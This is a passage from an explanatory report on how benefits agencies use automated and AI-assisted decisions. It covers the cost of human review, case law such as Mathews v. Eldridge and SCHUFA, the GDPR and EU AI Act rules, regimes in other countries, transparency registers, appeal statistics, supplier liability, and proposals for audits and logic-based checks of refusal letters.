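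| Review per claim | Errors caught | Processing cost including review | Full cost | Cost to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | £15 | £67 | £32 |
| 2 minutes | 10% | £16 | £62 | £31 |
| 15 minutes | 40% | £20 | £51 | £30 |
| 30 minutes | 70% | £25 | £41 | £30 |
| 60 minutes | 85% | £35 | £43 | £38 |
| Official decides, no software | – | £50 | £62 | £54 |

A two-minute skim keeps nearly all of the processing saving, but the full cost is the same as if the council had never bought the software. A half-hour review gives up £10 of the £35 saving and has the lowest full cost. Reviewing 20,000 claims this way takes 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time officials. A business case that assumed near-automatic decisions would have left those officials out.

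The result depends on the catch rates. If half an hour of review caught only 10% of the errors, the full cost would be £72, more than with no review, and the council should either fix the review or stop using the software for these claims. It could use planted cases to find out which row of the table applies.

The last column shows why agencies may not carry out these reviews. A half-hour review saves the agency about £2 per claim and saves claimants about £24. The agency gets its £2 only when people would have appealed, which can be a year or more later, but the £10 for the official's time comes out of this year's budget.

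## Legal rights to challenge automated decisions

The law can require an agency to carry out reviews that it has little financial reason to fund. Some rules give people rights they can use to challenge decisions that affect them. Others require the agency to assess, record or publish its systems, which can help auditors but gives claimants no such right.

### What a safeguard is worth

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) is the leading American case on how much procedure a claimant is owed. The government stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reading his questionnaire and his doctors' reports, and offered him a hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court held that this was enough. It weighed how much the benefit mattered to the claimant, the risk of error under the existing procedure and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the burden of those safeguards on the government.

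The test resembles the formula for the full cost per decision, because both count the claimant's losses. In the earlier benefits example, a half-hour review cost £10 per claim and caught 70% of the errors, each of which cost £400. If the software is wrong 13% of the time, the review prevents about nine errors per hundred claims and is worth £36 per claim. If the software is wrong 3% of the time, the same review is worth £8. Whether the review is worth its £10 cost therefore depends on the error rate, which many agencies have never measured.

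It also depends on how well judges estimate what a claimant stands to lose. The majority reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on poverty, so most people could wait for a later hearing and back pay. In dissent, Justice Brennan pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture and were all sleeping in one bed.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automation undermines two checks on government decisions. Traditionally, the public can comment on a new rule before it takes effect, and an individual can contest how an official applies it. A programming mistake can escape both checks. Citron's main example was Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules. In effect, they had made new policy without public debate, and each claimant saw only an unexplained refusal.

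Citron also wanted courts to weigh the cost of a safeguard against its benefit to everyone the system affects, rather than to a single claimant. Paying an expert £30,000 to examine the code would be too much for a dispute over £4,000, but if the same code decides 10,000 claims, the examination costs £3 per claim. She also wanted agencies to test their software, record the rules it applied in each case and make hearing officers explain how far they had relied on it. Robodebt supports her approach, since the tribunal kept correcting individual debts while the formula stayed in use.

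### European rights against automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises. A public agency will usually rely on the last exception, and the law must then protect the person's rights. Under the other two, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

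Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency can have an official approve each result and argue that the article does not apply. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it when deciding whether to lend.

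The same reasoning seems to cover a benefits office whose officials nearly always follow a risk score. Polish job centre clerks changed the software's result in about 0.6% of cases, so they would have struggled to show that they were making the decisions. But the case concerned private lending, and national courts have to judge how heavily a particular office relies on its score.

A later ruling set out what the person can demand to know. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure it had actually applied, so that he could understand which of his data it had used and how. Sending him the algorithm would not be enough, but telling him how far different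 data would have changed the result could be.

An explanation of that kind would be very useful to a benefit claimant. If the office writes "you would have qualified if we had not counted the £900 deposit of 3 May as income", she knows which document to send. She would not know that from "we refused your claim because your income was too high". When the decision follows a fixed rule, the office can produce this explanation easily by rerunning the calculation without the deposit. It could also rerun a language model that had read the whole file and recommended refusal, but the model's answer might change for unrelated reasons, so the office would have to repeat the test several times.

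The court also ruled that a company that considers its method a trade secret must give the protected information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically bar disclosure of information that would reveal a trade secret.

These rights still apply only to automated decisions. Even if European law applied in Colorado, a parent in the state's child protection trial could not easily use the Austrian ruling to learn the risk score's undisclosed factors, because social workers often departed from the score and so were probably making the decisions themselves. Better human review can therefore weaken people's right to learn how a score works.

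In Spain, campaigners won access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the code in 2018 because it believed that the program wrongly rejected some eligible people. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and the lower courts agreed. In September 2025, the Supreme Court ordered the government to give access.

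Seven years is too long for someone who needs help with an electricity bill, but one organisation's persistence can benefit every applicant, much as Citron proposed. Access to source code is also more useful now than when Civio asked for it, because language models can search long programs for rules that do not match the law. It suits systems like BOSCO, which apply fixed rules. Auditors learn much less from the code around a model trained on data, so they also need the trained model and test cases, as Lighthouse Reports did in Rotterdam.

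### The AI Act's later deadlines

The "high-risk" systems under the EU's AI Act of 2024 include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, stop or reclaim them. Authorities will have to tell people when such a system is used in decisions about them, assign trained staff to oversee it, keep its logs and assess its effect on fundamental rights.

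The EU has since postponed most of this through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the new dates on one page.

| Rule for systems that decide on public benefits | Date |
|---|---|
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, though its effect before December 2027 is doubtful |
| Duties for new systems | 2 December 2027 |
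| Duties for systems already on the market or in use by then | 2 August 2030, or when the design changes significantly |

An authority that buys a system before December 2027 and makes no major changes to its design gets up to 32 more months to comply. The delay was mostly for practical reasons. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies can use to show compliance. They published the first one in October 2026.

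Article 86 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, applies to people who consider that a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, so it still applies when an official is involved, whereas under the GDPR an official's involvement can remove the right.

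It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amendment postponed three sections of Chapter III, but the European Commission's *Article 86* places the right in Chapter IX, which has applied since August 2026. However, the rule that makes a benefits system "high-risk" is in one of the postponed sections, so an authority could argue that nothing yet falls under Article 86. A claimant would probably do better to rely on the GDPR. Even when the AI Act applies fully, AlgoSoc expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect because the GDPR already has an equivalent right.

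The amendment also changed some protections permanently. The law lets a supplier register a system in a high-risk area as not high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The supplier no longer has to publish a short summary of its grounds for this. But authorities that use a system may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This could lead to better audits, because many authorities lack the data to tell whether a score disadvantages an ethnic group.

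The AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt or Michigan's MiDAS, two of the three failures that inquiries examined. It is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, such as Robodebt's averaging and MiDAS's logic tree. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any automated processing of personal data, so it matters more than the AI Act for councils that automate with fixed rules.

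### Rules outside the EU

| Place | Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a claimant gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Main provisions on automated decisions in force since February 2026 | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest it |
| Canada | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In force since 2019, federal bodies only | Notice, an explanation and information on how to challenge the decision |
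| Australia | Amendment to the Privacy Act | Starts on 10 December 2026 | A general statement in the agency's privacy policy |
| US federal government | White House memorandum of April 2025 | In force, but the executive can replace it | Human oversight and appeal for high-impact uses, with no required notice |
| North Carolina | Responsible Use Framework | In effect as a duty on agencies | No enforceable right specific to AI |

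Britain's version of Article 22 used to ban solely automated decisions with serious effects unless an exception applied. The 2025 Act allows most of these decisions, with safeguards. It defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so in principle a decision that gets only token human approval still counts as solely automated. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, which would include most decisions about social care.

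British claimants also have older rights that apply however an office makes its decision. Someone refused Housing Benefit, for example, can appeal to an independent tribunal. Adult social care in England has no such tribunal. Parliament provided for an appeals system in the Care Act 2014, but successive governments have not introduced it. Someone whose care package is cut because of a sentence in an AI-written note can complain to the council and then to the ombudsman, or seek judicial review, in which a court mainly examines whether the council acted lawfully. Their rights against automated decisions probably don't apply if a social worker signs the assessment.

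Canada's directive is more detailed. Federal departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places a system at one of four levels according to its likely effect on people. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024), which compares tools for assessing AI risk, reports that this questionnaire and a similar one from New South Wales contained only a few questions about whether people can contest a decision. The directive does not cover Canadian cities and provinces, which run most local services.

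Australia's Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted the commission's recommendations in full or in principle and held a consultation on the framework that ended in January 2025. The privacy rule in the table is narrower. It requires agencies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they use software to make or help make, so a claimant disputing a debt learns little from it about their own case.

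A reform of Australia's tribunals comes closer to fixing what went wrong. In October 2024 a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the one whose rulings the department had ignored. The new tribunal has a panel for cases that raise issues of wider significance, and Parliament revived a council that monitors administrative review as a whole. The department could still decline to change its method, but it would find it harder to treat many similar rulings as isolated mistakes.

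*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) describes how a 2024 memorandum required US federal agencies to offer notice of AI use, a way to opt out, human review and appeal. The memorandum's replacement in April 2025 kept human oversight, appeal and the public inventory of AI systems but dropped notice and the opt-out, so people still have a right to appeal but are no longer guaranteed to be told that AI was involved. The inventory began in 2020 and has survived every change of administration.

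North Carolina's AI framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but by its own terms it creates no enforceable right. The state also plans to disclose AI use to benefit claimants by March 2027, and gives an owner and date for each of its recommendations. Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of the state's AI council and analysed 49 policy documents from 19 states. They found nothing in effect that let a claimant insist on learning that AI was used, challenge its role or have an AI error corrected. Claimants can still use the state's ordinary benefit appeals, and other laws might help them, since the study did not cover every statute.

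They warn of "legitimacy before protection", the risk that inventories and published plans could make legislators believe they have dealt with the problem. They have not shown that this is happening, and suggest watching whether the promised measures arrive on time. Colorado chose a middle course in May 2026, when it replaced its AI Act with a law that gives consumers notice, correction and human review but lets only the attorney general enforce it.

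Statutes seem to last longer than executive policies but take longer to adopt. The American notice requirement lasted about a year. Canada's directive has lasted since 2019, although the government could amend it without Parliament. The AI Act took years to pass, and the EU has since delayed much of it, but repealing it would require a new law.

### What registers contain

A public register could tell people which systems their government uses. Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries, from 42 federal bodies. Each entry gives details such as the system's purpose, developer, data and status. No field records how a person can challenge a result or how often the system is wrong. Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability".

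Das and colleagues report that 86% of the systems are for internal use, aimed at efficiency, which leaves about 57 others. The internal systems matter too. Only staff use the drafting tool in Colorado's unemployment office and the software that writes up care visits, yet both affect what an official asks a claimant or believes about them. Das and colleagues also found that the register has little information about staff discretion, training and how uncertain a system's results are.

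The study covers only the entries' contents, so it does not show that people lack remedies. A Canadian who objects to a federal decision can use the directive or an ordinary appeal, but someone who found the relevant system in the register would have to look elsewhere for those routes. Adding a contact, an appeal route and the latest tested error rate to each entry would cost little and would help claimants' lawyers connect separate complaints about the same system.

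Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard includes questions about appeals and review. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024, but MPs on the Public Accounts Committee found that the register held only 33 records in January 2025. Participation is optional for councils. Even when the questions are answered, the information can be inadequate. Newcastle's answer about its transcription tool covered objections to being recorded but not mistakes in the notes.

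The US inventory is larger. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites a count of 3,611 federal uses of AI, 445 (12%) of which the agencies themselves classed as high-impact. But Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that found public evidence of implementation for fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements, although the government may have met others without leaving a public record.

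There is much less evidence on whether people find out that an automated system played a part in their own case. They have often had to rely on other people's work, such as the freedom of information requests in Britain and the journalists' audit in Rotterdam.

The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge erroneous decisions made by opaque algorithms. This is partly right. Someone whose £900 deposit the council has miscounted would benefit greatly from knowing about the miscount, but not from knowing that "AI assisted with this decision". Knowing that a system was involved is more useful to advisers and courts, because they can then ask whether the same fault has harmed other people.

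### How many people appeal, and how many win

The registers do not link systems to appeals, so nobody can use them to work out how often people successfully challenge AI-assisted decisions. Figures for ordinary decisions suggest that few errors reach a tribunal. In Britain, claimants of Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, have won roughly two-thirds of the appeals decided at a hearing over the past decade, but fewer than one in ten initial decisions leads to an appeal. The ombudsman for English councils has recently upheld around four in five of the complaints it investigated in detail, after screening out most of the others.

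Such figures are easy to misread. Eldridge's lawyers and the government gave the Supreme Court reversal rates for the same disability system that ranged from 58.6% of one group of appealed decisions to 3.3% of all decisions. The higher rate shows that many people who appealed had good reason to, but the lower rate is a poor measure of accuracy because it counts every decision that was not appealed as correct.

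Two invented systems can have identical appeal statistics and very different error rates.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 300 | 1,300 |
| Wronged people who appeal and win | 100 | 100 |
| Other people who appeal and lose | 50 | 50 |
| Success rate on appeal | 67% | 67% |
| Wrong decisions that stand | 200 | 1,200 |

In system A, one in three wronged people appeals, compared with one in thirteen in system B. An agency could defend system B by truthfully saying that 99% of its decisions are never overturned. Michigan was in a similar position until it re-examined the fraud penalties that people had not appealed.

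Appeal statistics are more useful for finding particular faults than for estimating the overall error rate, which requires random checks. If tribunals overturn most decisions that relied on one kind of document, the agency has a good reason to stop relying on it. The agency also needs a rule requiring it to report such results to whoever maintains the software.

### When a supplier provides the system

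Councils buy most of their AI, and Rystrøm and colleagues note that scholars disagree over whether the official who relied on a system, the agency that used it or the company that built it should answer for a mistake. For the claimant, holding the agency responsible is the most workable answer, because the agency made the decision, can change it and is the only one of the three that the claimant has dealt with. Article 86 of the AI Act likewise directs demands for an explanation to the organisation using the system.

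The agency can give that explanation only if the supplier provides the information. The SCHUFA ruling helps by making the producer of an influential score answerable to the person as well, which matters because a bank or benefits office may not know how the score works. The court was worried that people would otherwise be left without an explanation, because the producer could deny making the decision and its customer could not explain the score.

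The AI Act also covers authorities that put a general tool to a riskier use. A Dutch municipality that used an ordinary AI office assistant to judge who qualifies for benefits could become the legal "provider" of a high-risk system, because it had changed the tool's purpose. It would then take on the duties of a manufacturer, including testing and technical documentation. Under the amended Article 25, the original company must then supply documentation, technical access and information about known failures, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the tool into a high-risk system.

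A line in the supplier's terms could therefore leave the municipality with all the duties and none of the information. This is defensible because the municipality would have agreed to those terms, but a social worker or benefits clerk who pastes a case file into the assistant will probably never have read them. Councils can protect themselves with contracts that require the supplier to keep logs, disclose known faults, announce model updates and help with appeals. Many small councils lack the bargaining power to insist on this and would have to buy jointly.

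Responsibility can also fall entirely on the individual professional. A bill introduced in North Carolina in 2025 would protect an AI developer from liability for errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer used its product, and make the professional solely responsible to the client. The bill has not advanced since. British social workers are already in a similar position in practice, because councils rely on them to catch errors in AI-written notes.

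In Britain, the public body has to deal with the consequences when an AI tool makes an error. Browne Jacobson cites a West Midlands Police intelligence report, prepared before a football match, that included something an AI tool had made up. The error undermined the whole decision that relied on it. A public body may later recover money from its supplier, as Indiana did from IBM, but those damages did not help the families who had lost food stamps.

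### Could AI make government easier to check?

Caputo, a legal scholar, argues that governments need experts to deal with complicated problems, but the more expert an agency becomes, the harder it is for courts, legislators and the public to follow what it does. American administrative law has long faced this problem. Lawmakers and judges responded by requiring records, reasons and consultation, which eventually made government slow and no easier to understand. One agency took three years to change a single number in an air pollution standard, processing 700,000 comments and publishing a 200-page explanation.

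He thinks AI could break this trade-off by reducing the effort needed to understand decisions. An agency could use it to process claims, while courts and citizens used it to search the record, translate technical language and find the assumptions behind a decision. He proposes new legal rules under which agencies would keep a dossier on each system covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A significant change to a model would require a new legal process if it effectively changed the rule the system applies. Courts would give more weight to the decisions of agencies that had audited their systems against set standards.

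Audits are financially attractive for a council. The cost of human review rises with pay and with the number of cases. The cost of an audit doesn't grow with the number of cases in the same way, because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on its size, not on how many cases the council decides. The two tests in the earlier example cost £22,000 for a council that decided 20,000 claims, or £1.10 per claim. For an agency with 200,000 similar claims, the same tests would cost 11p per claim.

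Rewarding audits would also give agencies a reason to test their systems, which their budgets do not. A dossier would have exposed Robodebt's income averaging to any reader who understood that benefits depend on fortnightly income. A rule on model changes would matter when a supplier updates a language model without telling the council.

An audit describes a system's average performance, but a claimant needs the right decision in one case. Even if software is right 98% of the time, a court should not infer that an individual appeal is probably unfounded, because people with wrong decisions are the most likely to appeal. An audit can also find that a system meets one standard of fairness and fails another, as Amsterdam's did. Audits can help a court decide whether an agency may use a system at all, but they should carry little weight when someone disputes a fact about their own income.

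The other difficulty is that overseers may trust an AI summary of a record as readily as officials trust an AI summary of a case. Caputo says his proposals need monitoring, legal safeguards and testing in each field, and he considers direct checks on whether an agency's decision was correct more speculative. Nobody has yet tried the whole arrangement, so the case for it is still theoretical. But current models can read long records and find inconsistencies, so a trial is worthwhile. An advice charity could, for example, compare how many errors its volunteers find in real case files with and without such a tool.

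*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a more specific check for refusal letters. A language model translates the rules of CalFresh, California's food stamp programme, into formal logic, and the system puts the agency's explanation and the facts of the case into the same form. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, then checks the explanation against the rules and identifies the legal provision responsible for any conflict.

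In an invented example, a letter refuses a household because its monthly income of $1,900 is over the limit, but the rules set the limit for a household of that size at $2,100. The letter contradicts the income rule, so the solver rejects the explanation and points to that rule. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla applied their system to 50 appeal decisions on matters such as income, residency and student status. It found legal faults in explanations that could look complete to a human reader.

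A failed check means that the explanation does not justify the decision under the law, though the decision may still be right for another reason. An explanation can also pass when the decision is wrong, because the system takes the stated facts as given. If software had misread an income of $1,200 on the payslip as $2,500, a letter stating $2,500 would still pass. For the same reason, the check would probably have missed Robodebt's main fault, unless someone had added a rule that a yearly average cannot be used as fortnightly income.

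The language model may also encode a rule wrongly, and the solver would then apply the mistake to every letter, much as Colorado's software did with its 900 rules. But the solver's rules are explicit and cite the regulations they come from, so a lawyer can check them once for all cases. The evidence is also thin. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla did not have the original case files, so they reconstructed the explanations from the appeal decisions, and disputed cases may contain more faulty letters than ordinary ones.

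Even so, this is one of the few proposals that could make decisions easier to contest at almost no cost per case. An agency could check every refusal before sending it and have an official rewrite the ones that fail. If the government published the encoded rules, a claimant's adviser could run the same check on a letter after it arrives. The claimant would then know which provision to cite in an appeal, though an official or a tribunal member would still have to look at the payslip.
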